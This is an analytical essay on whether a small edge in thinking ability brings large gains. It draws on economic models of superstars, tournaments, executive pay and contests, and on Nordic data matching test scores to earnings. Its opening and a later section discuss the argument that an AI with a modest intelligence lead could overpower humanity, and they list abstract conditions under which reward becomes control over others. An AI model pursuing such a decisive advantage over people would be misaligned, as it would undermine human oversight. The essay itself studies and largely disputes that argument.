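# How much power a modest cognitive edge buys in competition

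## What the question means and how returns to ability are measured

Returns to ability are the gains that a person, an organisation or a machine gets from thinking better. They vary widely between settings. A chess player slightly stronger than the opponent takes slightly more than half the points, while a singer slightly better than the next one may sell most of the records. The question is how much a rival who thinks a little better can expect to gain, and in which settings a small edge brings a large gain. A cognitive edge is a difference in thinking ability between rivals, and it is meaningful only on a named scale, such as rating points in chess, accuracy in forecasting or standard deviations on a test. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread, and one SD on an IQ scale is 15 points.

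The question matters because one argument that AI threatens human survival depends on the answer. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) sets out this argument in order to dispute it. The argument is that people will build AI systems that think better than any human and have goals that conflict with human ones. Because more intelligence brings more power, these systems will either overpower humanity quickly or gather resources until they control the future. Supporters often add that human and ape brains differ little while human and ape achievements differ enormously, so even a short step past the human level should bring a huge gain. If so, a small lead in capability may be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. If a small lead brings only a small gain, dominating the world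 would take a very large lead, or something other than intelligence.

That argument depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to achieve one's goals, the link to power is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Presidents and dictators, who get their way more than most, would then be the most intelligent people alive. Häggström (2021) reports a related objection from Müller and Cannon, that the argument uses general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence, roughly skill at finding means to an end, in the other. A sound argument needs the same notion in both. The practical remedy is to measure thinking ability by itself, with a test, a rating or a forecasting record, before looking at what it brings.

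### Output, reward, winning and power

A small edge in ability can affect output, reward, winning and power differently. If one trial lawyer is a little sharper than another, her output, meaning her briefs and cross-examinations, is probably a little better. Her reward is what clients pay for that work, and it may be several times the other lawyer's if everyone with a large case wants the better one. Winning depends on finishing ahead by any margin, so a slightly better argument can win the whole case. Power is the ability to get one's way when others resist, and she may have very little of it, since the judge runs the courtroom and the client can dismiss her.

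These outcomes can change separately. If both lawyers improve by the same amount, the court hears better arguments, but each lawyer wins as often as before. AI Impacts makes this point about competitive tasks in general. An AI system could well beat humans at such tasks because there is always room to do better than an opponent, but the prize is fixed, so the system would gain no more from the contest than humans already did.

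Discussions of takeover tend to use evidence about one outcome, such as reward, to draw conclusions about another, such as control. AI Impacts disputes the idea that intelligence overwhelms every other advantage, citing a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, the modestly higher scores of elected representatives, and the fact that elephants do not rule gnats. The pay gap is weak evidence about control because it would be the same size whether or not clever people could make others obey them. Elected office is more relevant because it confers some authority, though within limits that other people set and enforce. The elephant example does concern control, but elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything.

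### Convex, linear and concave returns

Returns are linear when each extra unit of ability brings the same gain, convex when each brings a larger gain than the last, and concave when each brings a smaller one. If three successive points on a test add €1,000, €2,000 and €4,000 to a salary, returns are convex over that stretch. If the same gains came in the reverse order, returns would be concave.

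Convexity is easy to confuse with steepness. A small edge can be very valuable when returns are linear but steep, and returns can be convex yet so shallow that even the most able people gain little. Convexity matters when generalizing from the middle of the range, because a study of average people understates what the same edge is worth at the top if returns are convex and overstates it if they are concave. The probability of winning cannot exceed 1, so its curve must eventually flatten, however steep it is between closely matched competitors.

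Concave returns come about readily when thinking is one input among several. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks, some for machines and some for people, in which the slow tasks hold up the rest. Suppose machines take a share *s* of the research budget and become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. The rate of progress then rises at first by a factor of

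(1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) × s)^(−1/b),

where *b* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when bottlenecks are tighter. With *s* at one third and *b* at one half, doubling the machines' productivity makes progress 1.23 times as fast. A tenfold increase gives 1.68, a hundredfold increase 2.04, and an infinite increase only 2.25. That ceiling holds for a fixed division of labour. If machines of unlimited ability also took over 90 per cent of the tasks that human researchers now do, the limit would rise to 225. Taking over more tasks is not enough by itself either. If machines that now do half the tasks took over all the rest with no gain in productivity, progress would again be only 2.25 times as fast. In this model a very large acceleration needs both: machines that do their tasks much better, and machines that do many more of them. The model concerns output, and whether a laboratory's output gives anyone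 power is a separate matter.

Others suspect that returns to intelligence diminish even without external constraints. In March 2026 François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, conjectured that intelligence has an upper bound, and that improving it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. The economist Noah Smith, who had floated a similar idea a year earlier, discusses the conjecture in his newsletter Noahpinion and leaves it open. He adds that machines could still transform production if it were true, because their owners can run as many copies as they can pay for. A ceiling on individual intelligence would therefore limit what one mind gains from being cleverer than another, but not what an owner gains from having more minds.

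### Why the shape depends on the scale

A claim that returns to ability are convex requires a unit for the outcome and a unit for ability. Outcomes such as euros, games won and votes are easy enough to count. Ability is harder to measure, because test scores rank people but give little information about how far apart they are in ability.

IQ is the clearest example of a scale built from ranks. A test-maker counts a person's correct answers, finds where that count ranks among people of the same age, and assigns the number that the rank would have on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Someone who outscores 84 per cent of people gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98 per cent gets 130. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal by construction, and nobody has shown that they represent equal differences in thinking ability. An IQ of 200 would correspond to a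 rank of about one in 76 billion, which is many times the number of people alive, so an IQ in the thousands for an AI system would not correspond to any rank among people.

School tests have the same weakness. Jacob and Rothstein (2016), in *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems*, point out that researchers routinely treat a rise from 400 to 450 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, as equal to a rise from 700 to 750, generally without any basis. Bond and Lang compare test scores to the units of satisfaction in economic theory, because any rescaling that keeps everyone in the same order is potentially as valid as the original. The choice of scale can therefore determine a study's result. Jacob and Rothstein cite Bond and Lang's finding that the gap between black and white American pupils changes by anywhere from zero to 0.6 SD between kindergarten and third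 grade, depending on the test and the rescaling.

Five invented people show what this does to the shape of returns.

| Person | Ability percentile | IQ | Earnings percentile | Earnings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 81 | 30 | €24,000 |
| B | 30 | 92 | 40 | €28,000 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 50 | €33,000 |
| D | 70 | 108 | 60 | €40,000 |
| E | 90 | 119 | 70 | €49,000 |

Each step of 20 percentiles in ability raises earnings by 10 percentiles, so in percentiles the relation is exactly linear. In euros, the same four steps add €4,000, €5,000, €7,000 and €9,000, which is convex because the gap between neighbouring earnings percentiles widens towards the top, as it does in most countries. If ability is measured in IQ points instead, an extra point adds about €360 between A and B, €630 between B and C, €880 between C and D, and €820 between D and E, so returns are convex at first and then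 very slightly concave. All three descriptions are correct. Real data can behave in much the same way. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, finds that returns to ability among Finnish men steepen more visibly at the top in euros than in percentiles.

One solution is to convert scores into a more meaningful measure, such as the years of schooling that people with each score go on to complete, or their average adult earnings. Jacob and Rothstein consider such scales easier to interpret, but warn that one based on schooling need not agree with one based on earnings. Converting scores to earnings also makes it impossible to study the shape of returns, because replacing each score with the average earnings of the people who got it makes earnings linear in "ability" by construction. It is safer to keep the original scale and name it. Data can settle whether an IQ point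 brings more euros above 120 than below it, but not whether "returns to intelligence are convex", because that claim doesn't specify a scale.

### Able people's earnings and high earners' ability

Even with the units fixed, the same data yield two different curves, and Terviö draws both. The first shows the average earnings of people at each level of ability, and the second shows the average ability of people at each level of earnings. Only the first describes the returns to ability, and even it doesn't prove that ability causes the differences in pay. The second describes what an observer can infer about someone's ability from their income, but people often read it as if it described returns.

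The gap between the two is largest at the top. Suppose that ability and earnings both follow normal curves, that the relation between them is linear, and that their correlation is *r*. People whose earnings stand *y* SD above the mean then have an average ability of *r* × *y* SD above the mean. Averaging over everyone in a selected group gives

mean ability of the group = *r* × *i*,

where *i* is the selection intensity, that is, how far above the average the group stands, in SDs, on the measure that selected it. For a normal curve, *i* is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction of people above it. The top 1 per cent begins 2.33 SD above the mean, where the height is 0.0267, so *i* is 0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67.

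With a correlation of 0.4, the top 1 per cent of earners therefore average 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 SD above the mean in ability. That is an IQ of about 116, which roughly one person in seven exceeds. About one in eight of these top earners would be below average in ability. Yet in this hypothetical example, every extra SD of ability brings the same 0.4 SD of earnings across the whole range. High earners are only moderately able because luck, health, family, ambition and everything else that affects pay also help determine who earns the most. If the relation held that far out, even the top one in a million would average an IQ of only about 130.

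A moderate correlation between ability and success produces only a slight upward shift in the scores of successful people, even when more ability brings greater success at every level. This weakens the popular argument that intelligence doesn't matter much because the rich and powerful don't seem especially brilliant. AI Impacts makes a version of that argument about politicians, whose scores it describes as only slightly shifted upwards. The arithmetic doesn't support the opposite view either, since a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 per cent of the variation in earnings to other factors.

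The product *r* × *i* is more useful as a benchmark. If a selected group scores well above it, that suggests ability counts for more near the top than lower down. A score well below it suggests the reverse, or that luck plays a larger part in the highest incomes. Because earnings in euros have a long upper tail and are far from normally distributed, the formula suits earnings ranks placed on a normal curve better than raw earnings.

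A correlation weakens within a group whose members have similar levels of the trait being measured, an effect called range restriction. Nearly all physics professors would score high on a reasoning test, so their scores may predict their success poorly, even though such scores predict success well in the whole population.

Some people extend this worry to the whole species, suggesting that humans may be so alike in ability that comparing them shows almost nothing about the effects of a much larger gap. AI Impacts doubts that humans are so alike, and cites chess as evidence. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Rough guesses from a chess forum put the gap between random moves and amateur play anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points, a range too wide to settle much. The history of chess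 programs is firmer evidence, because they reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the level of the world champion until 1997.

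## Economic models in which small differences in ability bring large rewards

In several economic models, a small gap in ability produces a large gap in reward. In Sherwin Rosen's model of superstars, more talent brings many more buyers. In a tournament, a narrow win brings a much larger prize, and in an assignment model, a slightly abler manager gets a much larger company to run. A contest success function describes how an edge changes the chance of winning. "Ability" in these models means whatever makes buyers, employers or judges prefer one person to another, rather than measured intelligence. The models therefore describe what an edge brings, but not how much of that edge comes from thinking better.

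### Superstars and the size of the market

According to Clement's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (2002), Rosen's 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars* began with two observations: the best performers in many professions earn very large sums, and they earn far more than second-rank performers, even though most customers can barely tell the two apart.

Rosen explained why small differences in talent bring large differences in earnings with two assumptions. Buyers regard several mediocre performances as a poor substitute for one outstanding performance, and technology lets one seller serve many buyers at little extra cost. If two singers' records cost about the same, most people buy the better singer's, and pressing another copy costs her almost nothing. Her earnings are the price times the number sold, and both rise with her talent. Returns to talent are therefore convex, meaning that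 earnings rise faster than talent does.

Suppose listeners will pay €10.50 to hear one singer and €10 to hear another. In halls with 300 seats, the first singer takes €3,150 a night and the second €3,000. Their voices stay the same, but if both sell recordings at the same price and nine listeners in ten buy the first singer's, she earns nine times as much from recordings as the second.

Clement also summarises a model by Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which markets are perfectly competitive. In their model, better copying technology at first raises every performer's pay at the same rate, but further improvements drive out the less able performers until one star supplies the whole market.

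The spread of television is a useful test because it changed the technology but presumably not performers' talent. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026) presents a study by Koenig of American entertainers between 1940 and 1970. Before videotape arrived in the mid-1950s, stations broadcast live shows filmed near their antennas, so many regions had their own television stars. A local station multiplied the potential audience of the area's largest show by about four and a half. It also nearly doubled the share of local entertainers in the top 1 per cent of American earners, while jobs for entertainers on middling pay became scarcer. But pay at the top rose much less than audiences did. Koenig's estimates imply that doubling the audience raised top entertainers' pay by about 12 per cent.

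The economist Moshe Adler doubted that a small edge in quality would bring a large profit, as Perri (2012) reports in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*. His objection was that if several sellers are nearly as good as the best one, and each could serve the whole market cheaply, they will compete on price until the best seller can charge only slightly more than cost. Suppose two singers have the same costs, and either could break even at €1 a copy by supplying everyone. If listeners value the better singer's recording at five cents more, she can't charge more than €1.05 without losing them, so she makes at most five cents a copy even if she supplies the whole market.

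At a profit of €0.05 per buyer, a million buyers bring in a profit of €50,000 on sales of just over €1 million, and a hundred million buyers bring in €5 million. Adler's objection therefore implies a limit on the profit per buyer, but a tiny advantage can still be valuable in a very large market.

Perri's model produces superstars without either of Rosen's assumptions. Buyers are equally happy with one unit of quality 2 or two units of quality 1, so price is proportional to quality. Each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, as it does for musicians who give live concerts. Better sellers charge more per unit, which makes it worth producing more units, so in Perri's worked example revenue rises with the square of quality. Five stars who are five times as good as the 75 ordinary sellers make up about 6 per cent of sellers and take 62.5 per cent of revenue. That is close to the concert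 market in the United States, where the top 5 per cent of artists took 62 per cent of revenue in 1982.

Under the same formula, a seller who is 5 per cent better than the rest earns about 10 per cent more revenue. Returns are convex in this market, but a small edge still brings a small gain. The stars in the example earn so much because they are five times as good as everyone else.

Surgeons and trial lawyers can't serve a mass audience, so their pay needs another explanation. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and Superstars*, considers a job that either succeeds or fails, and assumes that a client will accept a team of ordinary workers in place of a star if the team is equally likely to succeed. Each member of the team succeeds or fails independently, and one success is enough. If the star succeeds 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary worker 80 per cent, matching the star takes

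ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.43

ordinary workers. The star can therefore charge 43 per cent more for a success rate that is only 12.5 per cent higher. Whether this counts as a small edge depends on the scale, because the star also fails half as often.

Stardom may not require any gap in talent. In a 1985 article, Adler argued that people enjoy an artist more when they already know the work and can discuss it with others who know it too. Listeners then gain by choosing whoever is already popular, so if chance puts one of several equally good singers ahead, that singer tends to attract still more listeners. Perri's 2012 paper cites a related suggestion by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy that people copy the tastes of those whose acceptance they want. Where either process operates, a huge income isn't evidence of even a small advantage in ability.

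### Tournaments and the gap between prizes

In a rank-order tournament, prizes depend only on finishing order, so a narrow win earns as much as a large one. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why employers would pay this way. They gave the example of a vice-president whose salary triples on the day of promotion to president, although nobody becomes three times as skilled in a day. They argued that the president's salary is a prize, which gives every junior manager a reason to compete for the post and need not match what the president adds to the firm.

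In the basic model, two workers compete for a winner's prize, W₁, and a loser's prize, W₂, which the firm fixes in advance. Each worker's output is the sum of skill, μ, and luck, ε, and whoever produces more wins. Worker *j* beats worker *k* when the advantage in skill is larger than any disadvantage in luck:

P(*j* wins) = P(μⱼ − μₖ > εₖ − εⱼ) = G(μⱼ − μₖ).

G is the probability that the difference in luck falls below a given value. If each worker's luck is independent and has an SD of σ, the difference has an SD of σ√2. A given edge therefore raises the chance of winning much less when σ is large than when it is small.

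Workers in this model choose how much skill to acquire, and acquiring it is costly. Two workers with the same costs acquire the same skill, so each wins half the time and luck alone decides who gets the larger prize. A tournament can therefore give equally able workers very different rewards.

The size of the prize is a poor guide to the size of the edge for another reason. The gap between prizes that suits the firm and its workers best is

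W₁ − W₂ = V / g(0),

where V is the value of a unit of output and g(0) is the height of the curve for the difference in luck at zero. If luck follows a normal curve, the gap is about 3.5 × σ × V, so it grows with luck. When effort barely affects the result, workers need a larger prize to make effort worthwhile. A very large prize may therefore mean that the contest is very noisy, and not that the winner is much better.

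Competitors in the same tournament also tend to be similar in skill. Lazear and Rosen show that if anyone can enter any contest, weaker workers are better off entering the one meant for stronger workers, so firms use credentials and past results to decide who may compete. Those who qualify are closer in skill than the people who wanted to enter, which leaves more of the result to luck. Their model also stops working if luck plays too small a part, and they conclude that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor".

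Prizes can be very unequal even when they are based on the margin of victory. In 1902 Francis Galton proposed dividing prize money between the first two finishers in proportion to how far each could expect to finish ahead of the third. If speeds follow a normal curve, the winner gets about three times as much as the runner-up, because the fastest competitors are more widely spaced than those just behind them.

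### Matching able people to large companies

In assignment models, pay depends on the job as well as the person. Autor traces these models to Jan Tinbergen's work in the 1950s and Michael Sattinger's in the 1970s. Sattinger argued that a firm can't combine several workers into one super-worker, so it has to choose one person for a job such as chief executive. If the most able people get the jobs where ability matters most, earnings can be far more unequal than ability. *The Taxation of Superstars* (Scheuer and Werning, 2015) notes that someone 5 per cent more productive at any given task could in principle earn ten times as much.

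Autor sets out a version by Marko Terviö, in which a manager of ability *a* in a company of size *b* produces *a* × *b*. ("Size" here means the underlying quality of the company, apart from what the manager adds.) An extra unit of ability is worth more in a larger company, so larger companies outbid smaller ones, and the best manager ends up in the largest company, the second best in the second largest, and so on. A company pays its manager more than the next manager down by the value, at that company, of the small difference in ability between them. The pay of a manager at rank *i*, counting from the bottom at 0 to the top at 1, is the sum of all these steps:

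w(*i*) = w₀ + ∫₀ⁱ b(*j*) a′(*j*) d*j*,

where w₀ is what the least able manager earns and a′(*j*) is the rate at which ability rises with rank. Even if the steps in ability are equal, the steps in pay become larger towards the top, because companies become larger.

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, used this idea to estimate how much better the best American chief executives were in 2004. They took the 250th largest company as their reference. It was worth $25 billion, and a typical chief executive among the 500 best paid earned $8.34 million. If this company could employ the best chief executive for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by the fraction

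(αγ/β − 1) × (1 − 250^(−β)) × ($8.34 million / $25 billion).

α measures how quickly company size falls with rank, γ how a manager's effect grows with company size, and β how the best managers' talents are spaced. Gabaix and Landier set α and γ at 1 and β at two thirds, which makes the result 0.5 × 0.975 × 0.00033, or 0.016 per cent. For a $25 billion company, that is about $4 million. Yet with the same values, the best chief executive in the model earns 250^(1/3) = 6.3 times as much as number 250, or 530 per cent more.

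The 530 per cent figure is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't compare two real salaries. With α at 1, the largest company would be worth 250 times as much as the 250th, or $6.25 trillion, far more than any company was worth in 2004. The tiny gap in talent is also inferred from pay. Gabaix and Landier reason that a chief executive who could add 0.1 per cent to the reference company's value would be worth an extra $25 million to it. If the company declines to pay that much extra for a better executive, the expected improvement must be smaller than 0.1 per cent. This inference holds only if boards compete for talent and pay what it is worth to them. If weak boards or social norms also affect pay, salaries are a much poorer guide to talent.

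Even if boards do pay for talent, they can judge it only from noisy evidence such as past results. Gabaix and Landier therefore expect the true differences between executives to be larger than their own estimates. The 0.016 per cent figure is a share of a company's value, and nobody knows how many standard deviations of reasoning ability it represents, so it does not measure a cognitive edge.

Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, used pay and company values to reach a similar conclusion, that chief executives' pay varies mostly because companies differ. Small differences in talent can still add up across the economy. In an earlier version of the work, cited by Gabaix and Landier, Terviö used 1999 data to estimate that if the top 1,000 chief executives had all been only as good as the thousandth, the loss would have been $25 billion to $37 billion, compared with their total pay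 of $5 billion.

Changes in pay over time fit the model in some periods but not in others. American chief executives' pay and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as the model implies if talent stayed the same while the companies grew. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that pay continued to follow company value in later years. Between 2007 and 2009, value fell by 17 per cent and pay by 28 per cent. Over the next two years, value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent. But chief executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Gabaix and Landier concede that their basic model doesn't fit that period.

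The models also rank managers the same way for every company. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) casts doubt on this assumption by comparing "leaders", who hold high-level meetings across many functions, with "managers", who hold more individual meetings about core functions. Companies that hired leaders did better on average. In the paper's estimates, this is because some companies have the wrong type of chief executive, not because leaders are better everywhere. If so, part of what looks like superior talent is a better match between chief executive and company.

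In an assignment model, even a highly paid chief executive has very little bargaining power, because someone else is always almost as good. Autor notes that this changes if ability jumps at some point in the ranking. The person just above the jump has no close substitute and can claim all the extra value. A distinct lead, even a fairly small one, can therefore give its holder more bargaining power than a high rank among people of nearly equal ability.

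### Contests and decisiveness

A contest success function is a formula that turns rivals' strengths into their chances of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known one in 1980 to study how people compete for political favours. If two sides have strengths *x* and *y*, the first side wins with probability

P = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent *m*, called the decisiveness parameter, is a feature of the contest rather than the competitors, and it sets how strongly an advantage affects the result. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever its strength. When *m* is 1, each side's chance is proportional to its strength, so a side that is 10 per cent stronger wins 52.4 per cent of the time. The same side wins 61.7 per cent of the time when *m* is 5, 72.2 per cent when it is 10 and 99.2 per cent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side's chance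 of winning approaches 100 per cent.

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who studied conflict, compared Tullock's formula in 1989 with one based on the difference in strength:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where *k* is the decisiveness parameter. Elo ratings in chess use a formula of this kind. Lazear and Rosen's tournament gives almost the same curve if luck is normal, and decisiveness is then inversely proportional to luck. Halving the SD of luck doubles the decisiveness.

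A player's chance of winning rises with relative skill along an S-shaped curve. Suppose that each player's luck has an SD of 1, in the same units as skill. Improving from three units behind an opponent to two behind raises a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. The next unit adds 16 points, and the one after that, which brings the player level, adds 26. The next three units add 26, 16 and 6 points respectively. Returns to skill are therefore convex for the player who is behind and concave for the player who is ahead, and a small improvement is worth most when the two are level.

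As with earnings, the shape of the curve relating strength to the chance of winning depends on how strength is measured. If strength is *x* itself, the curve from Tullock's formula is concave when *m* is 1. When *m* is 3, it is convex until the chance of winning reaches one third and concave after that. If strength is the logarithm of *x*, the curve changes from convex to concave at a chance of one half for any positive *m*.

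How much a small edge helps depends on the format. If one player has an edge of 0.2 and each player's luck has an SD of 1, the difference in luck has an SD of 1.41. The better player then wins a single match with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.2 / 1.41 = 0.14, which is 55.6 per cent. In a best-of-101 series, luck largely averages out, and the same player wins about 87 per cent of the time. To win a 128-player knockout, the player has to win seven matches in a row. If every opponent is average, the chance of this is 0.556⁷, or 1.6 per cent, about twice the average entrant's 0.8 per cent.

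| SD of luck for each player | Wins one match | Wins a best-of-101 series | Wins a 128-player knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 72% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 87% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 99% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | Almost 100% | 56% |

A small edge in the knockout can substantially raise a player's expected reward, but the player remains unlikely to win. If the winner takes €1 million and luck has a standard deviation of 1, an edge of 0.2 raises an average entrant's expected prize from about €7,800 to about €16,500, yet the better player still receives no prize in more than 98 per cent of tournaments. This contrast is greater in larger fields. With about a million entrants and 20 rounds, the same edge makes a player more than eight times as likely to win as an average entrant, but the chance is still less than one in 100,000.

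Rivals may also be able to change how much luck affects the outcome. The weaker side gains from more luck, which moves its chances towards one half, and the stronger side gains from less. This is why a weaker army may prefer one risky surprise attack to a hundred small battles. The 87 per cent figure applies only if the weaker side has to keep playing.

### When magnified reward would also be magnified power

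In most of these models, other people grant the reward. Listeners buy the records, an employer sets the prizes and a board appoints the chief executive, and they could all do otherwise. A small edge that brings a large reward would also bring great power under conditions like these:

- The prize includes control over other people, or over things they can't do without. A successful singer gets the price of a record from each listener, while the winner of a struggle for the throne may get an army. Money counts here only so far as it can buy such control.
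- The people who depend on the winner can't turn to someone almost as good. Gabaix and Landier's best chief executive fails this test despite the enormous salary.
- The edge works on a large scale without anyone's consent. Recordings reach millions of people, but each of them chooses to buy. A way of watching or coercing millions of people at little extra cost would be different.
- Weaker rivals can't combine. In Perri's example of jobs that succeed or fail, two ordinary workers who each succeed 80 per cent of the time have a 96 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, which is better than the star's 90 per cent.
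- The contest is decisive, either because luck is small compared with the edge or because the same rivals meet many times and the overall score decides the result.
- The losers can't reopen the contest. An employer guarantees the prize in a tournament, but someone who seizes control may have to defend it again and again. A ruler who beats each yearly challenger with a probability of 55.6 per cent has only a 0.3 per cent chance of surviving ten challenges in a row.

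## Test scores and earnings in whole populations

Some of the best evidence on ability and pay comes from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which for decades tested most young men around the start of military service. Researchers can match the scores to the men's tax records from middle age. The matched data include very high earners, whom surveys usually miss, but hardly any women.

Two studies of such records disagree about the best-paid men. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) examined about 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice the average wage of the top 2 to 3 per cent, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works.

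Terviö repeated the analysis on about 336,000 Finnish men in a short preliminary note and found no levelling off. The gap in average score between neighbouring earnings percentiles kept widening up to the top, and 29 per cent of men in the top earnings percentile scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. In Sweden that share was flat above the 90th earnings percentile and fell steeply above the 97th. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries' curves look almost the same. Both are fairly flat among low earners and turn upwards at about the 40th percentile.

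### How the two studies differ

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the main sample | 59,387 | About 336,000 |
| Who they were | Joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003 | Born between 1962 and 1974 |
| Test | Four parts, taken before service | Three parts, taken in the first weeks of service |
| Share of men tested | 94% on average | 80% |
| Earnings, ages 35–45 | Wages | Wages and business income |
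| Highest wages | Recorded in full | Top 1% replaced by that group's median |

Both armies grade the test in nine bands, each half an SD wide except for the open-ended ones at the top and bottom. In principle the highest band begins 1.75 SD above the mean and holds about 4 per cent of men, so men at +1.8 SD and +3 SD get the same grade. The coarse top band doesn't explain the disagreement, because Terviö got nearly the same curve from a finer score built from the separate parts of the test.

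The average band also rises as test results improve. In Finland it rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 before the army reset the scale in 1996, and the Swedish sample averages 5.45, not 5. The height of the Swedish plateau therefore depends a little on whether it is measured from 5 or from the sample's average. The blogger persistentruminator notes in *IQ & Income* that in the paper's year-by-year graphs, no group of earners averages more than 1 SD above the median score of 5, which would be only about 0.8 SD above the sample's average.

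Finland's wage data are top-coded, which means the highest wages are replaced with a single figure. This affects almost 90 per cent of the yearly wages in the top earnings percentile. Top-coding blurs the ranking of the best-paid men, so it should make the Finnish curve look flatter than it really is and can't have produced the steepening. But it also means these data can't show much about differences within the top 1 per cent.

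The Finnish data also lack scores for a fifth of men, mostly those who chose civilian service or had a medical exemption. The army has scores for only 69 per cent of the lowest-earning tenth, compared with about 85 per cent of men at each earnings level above the 30th percentile. The missing high earners would need to have had very unusual scores to change the pattern among top earners.

The samples differ more than the tests do. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes the Swedish team's description of its sample. Of the 670,203 men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003, the team kept about one in 11, those with a test score and 11 full years of earnings centred on the age of 40. By that description, a man born in 1962 who went to work straight from school would be excluded because he started before 1991. Terviö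 kept about four in five of the men in his earnings data.

A later study supports the Finnish result. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö compared more than 350,000 men in Finland with a similar number in Norway, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their abstract. The results were very similar in both countries. Men in the top earnings percentile scored about 1 SD above median earners, who scored about 0.5 SD above the bottom percentile, and the curve was steepest at the top. Terviö worked on both papers, but the Norwegian data are an independent check because they come from a different test. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* describes that test, which has timed sections on arithmetic, word similarities and figures. The paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö passed peer review, and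 Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have published its replication package as *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*.

### What a constant return to ability would look like

In all three countries, the best-paid men average roughly +1 SD in ability, close to the +1.07 SD that the selection formula gives for a correlation of 0.4 between ability and earnings. An average of +2 SD would require a correlation of 0.75.

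The actual correlation may well be lower than 0.4. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, matched the Swedish army's scores to the tax records of about 1.2 million men. Scores and birth year together accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in log labour earnings, which implies a correlation of at most about 0.22. At that correlation, the top 1 per cent would average only about +0.6 SD. But very low incomes weigh heavily when earnings are measured in logarithms, and many of them reflect illness or time abroad, so the correlation is probably higher among men in steady work.

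How average test scores change as earnings rise is more informative than how high they are. If the relation is linear on normal curves and the correlation is 0.4, men at the 90th earnings percentile should average +0.51 SD, those between the 97th and 99th +0.83 SD, and the top 1 per cent +1.07 SD. The Swedish averages barely change over this range. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even though the top 1 per cent of the sample is only about 590 men, because the expected gap of 0.24 SD between the last two groups is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The slight dip at the very top could easily be due to chance.

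The Finnish curve, by contrast, is close to what a constant return would produce. Men at the 80th earnings percentile score on average at the 60th percentile of the test, those at the 90th score at the 68th, and those in the top 1 per cent score at the 80th. A linear relation with a correlation of 0.4 would give 60, 65 and 78. The curve looks steeper near the top because percentiles are spaced further apart there. On a normal curve, the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings are 0.44 SD apart, while the 90th percentile and the average of the top 1 per cent are 1.38 SD apart. The highest test band holds 4 per cent of all men and 29 per cent of top earners, which is not far above the roughly 23 per cent of top earners that the same correlation would put there.

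So the Finnish data don't require a theory in which ability suddenly matters more among the rich. But a constant return wouldn't explain why scores vary less among top earners. The middle half of scores spans about 1.5 SD among men in the lower half of earnings and only 0.9 SD at the top, while a simple linear relation would give about 1.2 SD throughout. Bratsberg and his co-authors found that almost no top earners had the lowest scores, though some high-scoring men earned very little. A reasonably good score seems to be close to a requirement for very high pay in these countries, but it is far from a guarantee.

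### Why the Swedish curve might flatten

Keuschnigg and his co-authors predicted a plateau because they thought family advantages and luck would matter most in the best jobs. Part of their reasoning comes from a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes. Denrell and Liu gave simulated people different levels of skill and put them through repeated trials. When the trials were independent, average skill rose in a straight line with the number of successes. When each success made the next more likely, a process called cumulative advantage, the people with the most successes were less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. A lucky start adds little to the totals of the most skilled people, who succeed nearly every time anyway, but a great deal to the totals of moderately skilled people, who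 are far more numerous.

Luck produces a plateau in the curve only if it matters more for extreme incomes than for ordinary ones. If luck is normally distributed and adds to skill in the same way at every income, it weakens the correlation but leaves the relation straight. Suppose 950 men have careers in which pay rises with ability and never exceeds €150,000, while 50 others join start-ups, where chance picks five to make €1 million each. The five richest men are then no abler than start-up workers in general, while the men just below them are the ablest of the 950.

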